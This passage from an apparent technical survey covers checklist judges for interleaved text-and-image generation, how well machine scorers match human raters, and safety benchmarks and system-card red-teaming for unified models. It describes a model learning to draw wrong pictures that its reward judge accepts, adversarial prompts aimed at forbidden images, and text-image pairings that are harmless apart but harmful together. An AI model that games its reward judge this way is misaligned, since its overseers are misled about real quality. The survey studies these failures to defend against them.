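| Is the picture free of visible defects? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nine of the 11 answers (82%) are "yes", and the first "no" identifies the faulty picture. The second "no" is misleading, because the third picture is correct and only looks out of place because the picture before it shows an uncut head of broccoli. If the developer used these answers as process rewards, training would penalise the correct picture as well as the faulty one. A safer method is to compare each picture with its own instruction first, and penalise it for a break in the sequence only if it also fails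 that comparison.

The score of 82% may also overstate the guide's quality. If a reader needs the second picture to learn how to cut florets, the guide has failed at something essential, and adding more easy questions would raise the score without improving the guide. The developer can mark some questions as essential and report both the average score and the share of answers that pass every essential question.

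A checklist written only from the user's request can miss details that the model introduces in an interleaved answer. If the user asks for a guide to grilled steak with vegetables and the model's second step says to cut broccoli into florets, the checklist won't test whether the picture shows florets. Some questions must therefore come from the answer's text, but a model could then make them easier to pass by writing vaguely, since almost any picture of broccoli fits "prepare the broccoli." A fixed set of questions written from the request and scored separately would reveal this, because vague instructions would fail a question such as "Does the guide explain how to cut the vegetables?"

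### Checklists in newer tests

Most new checklist tests cover only images. *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has 600 prompts, each with one to ten points to check, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judges all the points for an image in one pass. The team also trained a scorer that runs offline, which would suit developers testing many checkpoints.

*MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models generate pictures that combine elements from several input pictures. An interleaved answer needs a similar skill, because each new picture has to agree with the earlier ones. The benchmark's 2,390 requests come with yes-or-no questions about whether the output follows the instruction, stays consistent with the input pictures, arranges the elements plausibly, changes nothing that the user didn't ask to change, and looks good. A model can follow instructions well and still make unwanted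 changes. GPT-Image-1.5 scored 90.3% for following instructions but only 56.8% for leaving everything else unchanged. In a recipe, such a model might cut the broccoli as instructed but also change the chopping board. Scores for transferring attributes such as hairstyle or texture were about 11 percentage points lower with four input pictures than with two, which suggests that the later pictures in a long answer will be the hardest to get right.

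In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) looked for prompts that the best image models still fail. Scores on GenEval had risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90, so that benchmark could no longer separate strong models. Each of GenOlympiad's 801 prompts contains at least one strict requirement, such as 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. Easy questions about the picture come first, and a picture that fails any of them scores zero. The relaxed score gives partial credit for the hard questions, while the strict score counts only pictures that pass them all.

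| Model | GenOlympiad, strict | GenOlympiad, relaxed | MDMR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by writing code | 40.5 | 56.1 | Not tested |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 | 85.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 | Not tested |
| Nano Banana 2 | 12.4 | 25.4 | 81.2 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 88.8 |
| BAGEL | Not tested | Not tested | 41.9 |

GPT-Image-2 leads on MDMR-Bench but ranks below both Google models on GenOlympiad, so the choice of tasks can reverse a ranking. The GenOlympiad team selected prompts for their difficulty, so the low scores don't reflect performance on ordinary requests. Much of that difficulty is in working out what to draw. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. GPT-6 Astra's programs met the most requirements, but a separate judge rated their appearance 4.61 out of 10, compared with 5.08 for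 Nano Banana Pro's pictures.

### How well machine scorers match people

GenOlympiad also gives the clearest evidence that a judge's procedure matters. Vision-language models often miscount, so Hu, Bell and Zheng don't ask the judge directly whether a picture contains 23 dice. The judge goes through four steps:

1. It marks the evidence on the picture, for example with a box around every die.
2. It checks whether each mark is in the right place.
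3. If a mark is wrong, it tries again, up to a fixed number of times.
4. An ordinary program counts the boxes, adds up the faces and compares the results with the prompt.

To test grounding the judge's answers in the picture, the team had 41 people answer 365 of the questions, with three people answering each. On the 117 questions that needed grounding, the judge agreed with the majority of people 68.4% of the time when it answered directly and 91.5% of the time with grounding, an improvement far too large to be chance. Agreement over all 365 questions was 95.3%. However, the procedure needs an average of 59.5 judge calls per picture.

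When the judge can't place its marks, the software leaves that item out of the score. This happened more often with weaker models, and the rank correlation between the judge's failure rate on a model's items and that model's strict score was −0.92. A weak model's average therefore leaves out more of its pictures, quite possibly the most confused ones, which could make that average too high. Anyone using the method should report the share of items left out and have people score a sample of them.

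Zheng and colleagues checked their checklist judge on 5,924 yes-or-no answers about 800 pictures. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the majority of five people 85.3% of the time. Such a figure needs correcting for lucky agreement, which Cohen's kappa does:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side answers "yes". The reported kappa of 0.642 means that the judge's agreement beyond chance was nearly two thirds of the maximum possible, and it implies chance agreement of about 59%. Several judges also agreed with each other much more closely on checklists than on numerical scores.

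By contrast, a judge that gave overall marks to visual work agreed poorly with people. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on office tasks taken from real use at a company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the files the agents produced, reading text files directly and looking at images of slides, spreadsheets, PDFs and web pages. People also scored 24 files of each kind. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and people's was 0.790 for text files but −0.259 for visual files. The judge gave visual files an average mark of 0.49, while people gave them 0.67.

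With only 24 files, the true correlation for visual work could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.2. The audit therefore makes a strong positive correlation unlikely, but it doesn't show that the judge ranks visual work backwards. A second judge, GPT-5.4, ranked visual files much as Sonnet did, with a correlation of 0.866 over 1,428 cases, but this isn't evidence that either judge agreed with people.

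In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in the subtler task of judging which cultural values a picture conveys, such as whether a classroom scene suggests hierarchy or equality. Three people and three judges compared 60 pairs of pictures and said which picture expressed a value more strongly, or that the two were about the same. Two judges gave the same answer 74% of the time and two people 54% of the time, but the majority of judges matched the majority of people on only 38% of pairs, compared with about 33% expected from guessing among the three answers.

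Most of the disagreement was about ties. People rated the pictures about the same in 30 of the 60 pairs, while the judges did so in only five. In the 30 pairs where people preferred one picture, the judges chose the same one 22 times. The judges could therefore detect the value to some extent, but they also reported differences where people saw none. If such a judge supplied the reward, GRPO would train the model on those differences.

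### Why the results differ

The table below sets these checks side by side, roughly from questions about visible facts to judgments of overall quality.

| What the scorer decided | Study | Match with people |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a picture meets a countable or measurable requirement, with grounding | Hu and colleagues | 91.5% agreement |
| Yes-or-no questions about instructions and input pictures | Zheng and colleagues | 85.3% agreement, kappa 0.64 |
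| Whether a picture conveys a value | Lyu and colleagues | 84.2% agreement, kappa 0.65 |
| Which of two pictures conveys it more strongly | Lyu and colleagues | 38% agreement, kappa 0.15 |
| Coherence between text and pictures, 0 to 5 | Liu and colleagues | Rank correlation 0.40 |
| Quality of a whole answer | Xia and colleagues | Correlation 0.11 |
| Quality of a visual file | Zhong and colleagues | Rank correlation −0.26 |

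The main difference is in what the scorer is asked. The number of dice has one right answer, and a box around each die makes it easy to check, but usefulness to a colleague can't be checked that way. An overall mark also requires the scorer to decide how much each fault matters, and a judge may weigh faults differently from people even when it sees all of them. The results on values support this explanation best, because the same study found good agreement on whether a value was present and poor agreement on how strongly.

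Part of the difference comes from how well people agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues' annotators agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 (a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance). In the comparison of value strength, two people agreed on only 54% of pairs, which makes the majority judgment an unreliable standard that no scorer could match consistently.

The statistics also differ, and percentage agreement and correlation are not interchangeable. One very common answer can inflate agreement, as with InterMT's machine labels. Lyu and colleagues tested a cheaper version of their method on signs of uncertainty avoidance, and it agreed with people 88.3% of the time. Nearly all of that agreement was on pictures where both found no such signs, and the method detected only two of the 16 cases that people had found. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.20.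 Correlation, in contrast, drops when all the answers are about equally good, even if the scorer's errors are small. A validation report should therefore give the agreement, a measure corrected for chance, and the share of real faults that the scorer found.

The simpler method missed those cases because it listed possible evidence from the prompt, before anyone had seen a picture. The full method also looked for evidence in the picture. Across all the values, it found 132 cases that the simpler method missed, and people confirmed 117 of them. A recipe checklist written in advance has the same limitation, so it should end with an open question asking for anything else that contradicts the text, the earlier pictures or the request.

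When GPT-4o judged interleaved answers, its scores correlated with people's at 0.72 for text quality, but at 0.43 for coherence between pictures, 0.40 for coherence between text and pictures, and 0.30 for perceptual quality. The judge was weakest on the qualities that set these answers apart from plain text, and its low correlation on coherence between text and pictures is the most worrying result in the table. Multimodal RewardBench 2 showed that newer judges are better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but a developer should still validate each dimension separately, because a good average can come mostly from the text.

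### Reporting uncertainty

A tuned model and its predecessor should answer the same requests. The developer can then compute the difference in score for each request and report the average difference $\bar d$ with a 95% margin:

$$\bar d \;\pm\; 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of requests and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. If $s_d$ is 1 point on a five-point scale, 100 requests give a margin of about 0.20, and InterleavedBench's 815 requests give a margin of about 0.07. We count requests rather than pictures because pictures in the same answer tend to succeed or fail together. Treating six pictures in one recipe as six independent tests makes the margin too small.

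Lyu and colleagues use a bootstrap to estimate how much their scores depend on which scenarios happened to be in the test. They resample the scenarios at random 5,000 times, allowing repeats and keeping everything that belongs to one scenario together, and recompute the scores each time. They also widen the intervals when they compare many scores at once. A developer who reports five dimensions on ten tasks should do the same, because about two or three of the 50 differences would otherwise look significant by chance.

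A separate check is to sample the model again. Lyu and colleagues generated five pictures per prompt with three image generators, and 87 of 90 overall scores kept the same direction, although individual pictures varied. Interleaved answers may vary more, because an early choice affects everything after it. Generating two or three answers per request would show how much they vary.

None of these intervals accounts for the judge's errors. If people also score a random part of the test, the developer can estimate the judge's average error and subtract it. Suppose the judge gives a model 4.2 on average, and on 200 answers that people also scored, the judge's scores are on average 0.3 higher than theirs. The corrected score is then 3.9. The developer has to estimate the error separately for the model before and after tuning, since tuning can change how much the judge overrates the answers.

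### Why the judge that gave the reward can't grade the run

That change is most likely when the judge also supplied the reward. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of pictures that match their step and 30% of those that don't. Before training, 60% of a model's pictures match, so the judge accepts 69% of all pictures. Training then rewards whatever the judge accepts. The model might learn to draw more florets, or it might learn to draw the kind of wrong picture that the judge accepts, such as a whole head of broccoli half hidden by a knife. If the judge then accepts 90% of the wrong pictures, its overall acceptance rate rises to 93%, and the run looks like a success even though only 60% of the pictures match, as before.

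Testing on held-out requests doesn't solve this, because the judge makes the same mistakes on new requests. A second judge helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Nie and colleagues used one set of scorers for rewards and another for testing, which makes their gains more credible. But judges can share errors, as the two judges of office files did, so a second judge can reveal problems but can't rule them out.

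Problems can arise even without training. In a study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote captions, DALL-E 3 generated pictures from them, and GPT-4o then judged the results. It gave this pair 4.55 for coherence between text and pictures, against 4.13 for Gemini 1.5 with another generator. People rated the two pairs almost equally, at 2.31 and 2.27 on a scale that went up to 3. GPT-4o may have favoured pictures that followed its own captions, or it may have noticed differences that people's coarser scale hid. Liu and colleagues left the judge's bias to future research.

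### When people still have to score

People still need to check an automated judge whenever it is used on a new kind of answer, because good results on single pictures don't carry over to six-step guides. People also need to judge whether an answer is useful. The best test of a recipe is to have someone cook from it, and a handful of such trials can reveal a missing step that neither an automated judge nor a quick reader would notice. People, preferably from the groups who will use the product, also need to judge questions of taste and cultural meaning.

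The last case is comparing a tuned model with the old one to decide whether to release it. The two are often close in quality, and judges tend to report differences between close answers that people don't see. A practical design uses 200 requests, with three raters comparing the old and new answers to each. As in Zheng and colleagues' study, the raters shouldn't know which model wrote which answer, and the order should be random. They should also be able to declare a tie. Without ties, 200 comparisons give a margin of about 7 percentage points, so the new model needs to win at least 57% before the developer can be confident that people prefer it. Raters should also note the main fault of each losing answer, because a model can win on attractive pictures while its instructions get worse.

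## Safety tuning and safety tests

All the quality tests so far assume that the model should answer the request. When it shouldn't, a model that produces both text and images can fail in ways a text-only model can't. It may refuse in words but draw the image anyway, or draw something it would decline to describe. It may also produce text and an image that are harmless separately but harmful together.

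A model that refuses harmful requests for text may not refuse them for images. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Janus-Pro refused 39.8% of harmful requests for text and none for images. Janus-Pro doesn't decide when to start an image, so it can't decline to make one. A model that does decide, such as DuoGen, can learn not to start an image when the request is harmful.

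Combined harm can happen by accident. If a user asks which wild mushrooms go with steak, the text might correctly describe an edible species while the picture shows a poisonous lookalike. Separate filters for text and images would both pass the answer, and a reader who trusted it could be poisoned. Combined harm can also be deliberate, as when someone pairs an ordinary portrait with a neutral sentence so that together they accuse the person shown.

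### UniSAFE: one harmful result, several kinds of request

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the form of a request affects how often a model produces something harmful. It starts from 781 descriptions of unacceptable images and 1,226 of unacceptable text. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each image description into four requests and each text description into three, and experts filtered the resulting 6,802 requests. When a request has several parts, each part is meant to look harmless alone.

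Three vision-language models scored every response, giving 0 for a refusal, 1 for a harmless answer, 2 for a moderately harmful one and 3 for a highly harmful one. On a sample of responses, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with those of three people. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both a judge and one of the models under test, so its own results should be read with some caution.

The benchmark covers 15 models. The table gives the percentage of responses that the judges considered harmful for four of them.

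| Output | Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | BAGEL | OmniGen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | Draw from text | 26.4 | 44.0 | 66.8 | 55.8 |
| Picture | Edit a picture | 29.0 | 51.6 | 55.0 | 44.9 |
| Picture | Combine two pictures | 34.8 | 43.5 | Not supported | 26.1 |
| Picture | Edit over several turns | 31.3 | 53.9 | 60.2 | 17.4 |
| Text | Reply to text | 6.2 | 36.4 | 54.5 | 44.3 |
| Text | Reply to a picture | 5.5 | 26.5 | 46.1 | 32.8 |
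| Text | Reply to text and a picture | 12.7 | 36.0 | 42.0 | 34.6 |

Twelve of the models can produce both pictures and text from a text request, and 11 of them produced harmful pictures more often than harmful text. For GPT-5, harmful pictures were about four times as frequent. The paper's prose puts GPT-5's rates for text below 5%, but its table gives 5.5% to 12.7%. The comparison between pictures and text is rougher than the comparisons within each group, because the two groups cover different harmful results. Gemini's scores also come from two models, one for pictures and one for text.

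Lee and colleagues warn that combining pictures and editing over several turns are especially risky. That holds for GPT-5, but Gemini did no worse at combining pictures than at drawing from text, and OmniGen2 did much better at both tasks.

OmniGen2's low rates probably reflect failure to carry out the request. Its average rating for editing over several turns was 1.29, which would be lower if the model had often refused. The clearest case is an earlier model, Show-o. When it replied to pictures, none of its responses were harmful and its average rating was exactly 1.00, so it never refused and never fulfilled a request.

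A model that produces both text and images can become less safe as it improves. Show-o2 gave harmful replies to 39.9% of requests that combined text and a picture, up from 5.3% for its predecessor, Show-o. Show-o2 also uses a different language model, so its better skills may not be the only cause. For pictures, Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.53 between GenEval scores and harmful output, but the correlation across the four models they list in that comparison is about −0.28.

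When asked whether their own outputs were unsafe, most of the stronger models agreed with the outside judges only about 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. A developer who uses self-reward to improve pictures should therefore get the safety score from a source other than the model itself.

### Does adding image generation weaken safety?

Many unified models start from a language model that already refuses harmful requests. Peng and colleagues built Uni-SafeBench to find out whether those refusals survive when developers add image generation. It has 2,939 harmful requests in seven tasks:

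- writing harmful text (630 requests)
- drawing harmful pictures (390)
- editing pictures harmfully (229)
- answering questions about pictures, in four versions where the harm lies in the picture (467), the question (454), both (455), or only the combination (314)

The evaluation covered two language models, three vision-language models and 11 unified models. The judge, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, makes two decisions about each response, one considering it alongside the user's intent and the other considering it alone. An instruction to disconnect a red wire may look harmless alone but be dangerous if the user's picture shows high-voltage equipment. A gory picture is unsafe whatever the user intended. A response counts as safe only if the judge finds it safe in both decisions.

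The judge agreed with people on about 94% of decisions of each kind. A much larger version of the judge labeled more responses unsafe given the user's intent, 31.2% compared with 23.3%. The paper concludes that its results are unlikely to overestimate safety, but they do overestimate it if the larger judge is right.

Most of the open unified models gave safe responses to fewer than 70% of the requests they could process. The rate was 53.1% for BAGEL and 38.8% for Emu3, the predecessor of Emu3.5, compared with 92.6% for the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. These rates cover different tasks because Qwen2.5-VL can't generate images. Requests for harmful text allow a fairer comparison because all the models can answer them.

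| Model | Starting point | Makes pictures | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Not applicable | No | 98.1% |
| Show-o2 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | 89.4% |
| Tar-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | 66.0% |
| BAGEL | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat | DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base | No | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B-Base | DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base | No | 64.8% |
| Janus-Pro | DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base | Yes | 63.5% |

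The first four rows show that safety can be lost. BAGEL and Tar-7B started from a model that almost always responded safely, but they do so less often. Peng and colleagues also measured how much probability each model gave to refusal-like words at the start of a reply. It was 94% for Qwen2.5, 17% for Tar-7B and about 0.002% for BAGEL. These requests contain no pictures, so poor image understanding can't explain the loss of safety.

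But the rows don't show that training to generate images caused the loss. BAGEL's developers changed the data, training objectives and architecture together, and further training on almost anything can make a model refuse less often if the new data contains no refusals. Show-o2 started from the same model as BAGEL and lost far less, so how developers train these models must matter a great deal.

The DeepSeek rows suggest the same conclusion. Peng and colleagues compare Janus-Pro with DeepSeek-VL-Chat, which has had safety tuning, but Janus-Pro started from a base model without it and so had little refusal behavior to lose. DeepSeek-VL-Base started from the same point, has no safety tuning and cannot generate images, and it scores almost the same as Janus-Pro. DeepSeek-VL-Base did better than Janus-Pro when a harmful question came with a harmless picture (61.0% against 46.0%), though the two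 models' training data also differs.

A controlled test would train two copies of the same safety-tuned language model on the same text and image questions for the same number of steps, adding image generation for only one of them. Without such a test, the right conclusion is Peng and colleagues' more cautious one, that current training procedures don't reliably preserve the language model's safety. Developers who tune BAGEL should assume that they will need to retrain it to refuse harmful requests.

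### Training refusals in words and pictures

Safety tuning usually begins with supervised examples. For a unified model, a refusal example pairs a harmful request with a short reply that declines and ends without the token that starts a picture. Other examples should offer a safe alternative. If a user asks for a realistic photograph of a deep cut to illustrate a first-aid guide, the model could give frank written instructions with a labelled line drawing.

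If the loss is averaged over all tokens, refusals carry little weight because they are short. One short answer with two pictures, like the example in the section on supervised tuning, counts as much as 55 refusals of 40 tokens each. A developer should therefore set the share of refusals by token count, or give refusals extra weight.

Preference pairs can then target particular failures. If a model refuses a request in text but still generates the image, the preferred answer is the refusal alone, and the rejected answer is the same refusal followed by an image. If the rejected answer includes the whole image, its thousand or so image tokens outweigh the token that starts the image, which determines whether the model generates one. Cutting the rejected answer off just after that token focuses the training on it.

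When a request warrants a picture but the model tends to draw an unsafe one, the preference pair should contain one safe picture and one unsafe picture. A flow-matching model can learn from such pairs through Diffusion-DPO, provided the developer checks that the denoising error on the safe pictures falls during training.

The remaining method scores helpfulness and harm separately. With one combined score, an excellent recipe could make up for a dangerous picture. The alternative is to maximise helpfulness $R$ while keeping average harm $C$ below a limit $d$:

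$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - d\big)$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ rises during training when harm is above the limit and falls when harm is below it. For an interleaved answer, the harm score should be the highest of the scores for the text, the pictures and the two together. In the mushroom example, these might be 0, 0 and 0.9. Their average of 0.3 could fall within the limit even though the answer should fail.

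These methods have been tested far more on text models than on models that also generate images. Supervised refusals work for text, as Qwen2.5 shows. Of the nine open unified models in Uni-SafeBench, Peng and colleagues mark only Chameleon as safety-tuned. It gave safe responses 99.3% of the time, but they couldn't test its images because the available version doesn't generate any. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* applies a DPO loss on preference pairs to models that output only images. Scoring helpfulness and harm separately comes from work on text models. Neither UniSAFE nor Uni-SafeBench compares training methods, so their results don't show which would work best on interleaved answers.

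The harm scorer needs to be tested separately. Multimodal RewardBench 2 contains no safety preferences, so a high score on it does not show whether a reward model recognises harm.

### Safeguards in the model and around it

Developers of commercial systems supplement safety training with filters around the model, which check requests before it answers and images before the user sees them. Lee and colleagues counted refusals by the model separately from refusals by the surrounding system. In text tasks, most of GPT-5's refusals came from the model, while most of Gemini's came from the surrounding system. In image tasks, all refusals for both came from the surrounding system.

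OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-4o system card* (2025) covers the company's first image generator built into a chat model. Its first safeguard is the chat model's own trained refusals, and filters on prompts and finished pictures come after it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a later system in more detail:

| Safeguard | Where it lies |
|---|---|
| Removing explicit and other harmful material from the training data | In the model's training |
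| A language model that checks the request before image generation starts | Around the image model |
| A safety model that checks the text and pictures going into the image generator | Around the image model |
| The same safety model checking the finished picture | Around the image model |

The card doesn't describe any training that teaches the image model itself to refuse, or any check of a finished picture against the reply text around it. The mushroom answer could therefore pass, because nothing is wrong with its picture on its own.

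OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. The card covers two versions of the model, Sunburst and Flare, and compares them with the earlier Images 2.0.

| Result | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture | 77.0% | 79.4% | 75.2% |
| Blocked | 21.9% | 19.2% | 23.1% |
| Unsafe picture shown | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

The differences in the last row are too small to rule out chance. Because every prompt was adversarial, these rates are much higher than a typical user would see.

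How much the system relies on its filters depends on the subject. For sexual content, Sunburst produced a safe picture for only 10.4% of prompts and the system blocked 89.1%, so nearly all the protection came from blocking. For criminal and other wrongdoing, the system blocked 10.2% of prompts and showed an unsafe picture for 2.86%, the highest rate of any category. About one in five of the prompts in this category that didn't produce a safe picture produced an unsafe one. The system showed no unsafe pictures for extremism, but the published percentages suggest that this category had only 39 prompts, so the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

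The card also covers harmful text in images. OpenAI had the models answer biology and cybersecurity questions with text inside an image, and graded the answers as it would a text model's. Neither model reached the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI still applies its biological safety rules to every input and output image as a precaution.

OpenAI released a newer version on 4 November, according to *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). The company's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it, so the rates above describe the previous version. *Introducing Images 2.6* also reports that people now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products. At that volume, one unsafe image in a million would mean 4,000 a week.

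Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports some safety results as changes from the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Flash: −3.1% on safety when replying to text, −2.3% on safety when replying to pictures, and −10.4% on a test of unjustified refusals. All three results concern text answers, and they can't be compared with OpenAI's because they don't include the rates themselves. For pictures, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* card says that the company developed the model with its internal safety and responsibility teams. UniSAFE's rates of 43.5% to 53.9% are for an older Google image model, so they may not apply to this one.

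Open models come without most of this protection. A developer who releases a product based on BAGEL has to add the filters separately, and anyone else who downloads the weights can leave them out. That makes refusals in the model itself more valuable for open models than for commercial ones.

### Measuring wrongful refusals too

UniSAFE and Uni-SafeBench contain only harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on either. Peng and colleagues try to detect such models by also reporting scores on ordinary ability tests. Chameleon scored 24.5% on MMBench, which they attribute to indiscriminate refusals. But MMBench counts refusals as wrong answers, so the score could also come from poor image understanding. On MMLU, which contains only text, Chameleon scored about the same as DeepSeek's chat model.

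The Images 2.5 card doesn't report a rate of wrongful refusal either. Its tests with adversarial prompts can't measure that rate, because they count a block as a success even when the finished picture would have been harmless.

To measure wrongful refusals, a developer needs legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones. For a recipe model, these would include requests about boning meat, sharpening a knife and flambéing a sauce. A filter that looks for blood might also block a picture of raw steak, and an interleaved answer with more pictures is more likely to contain such an error. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless pictures, about 6% of recipes with six pictures will lose at least one. The text may then refer to a missing picture.

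The developer should run both sets of requests with the filters on and again with them off, because the filters can hide whether tuning has changed the model's own behaviour. Each answer needs separate verdicts on its text, its pictures and the two together. People should check a sample of these verdicts, since automated judges make mistakes here as they do on quality. The sets also have to be large enough, because even if a model gives no harmful answers, it takes about 300 harmful requests to show with 95% confidence that its true rate of harmful answers is below 1%.
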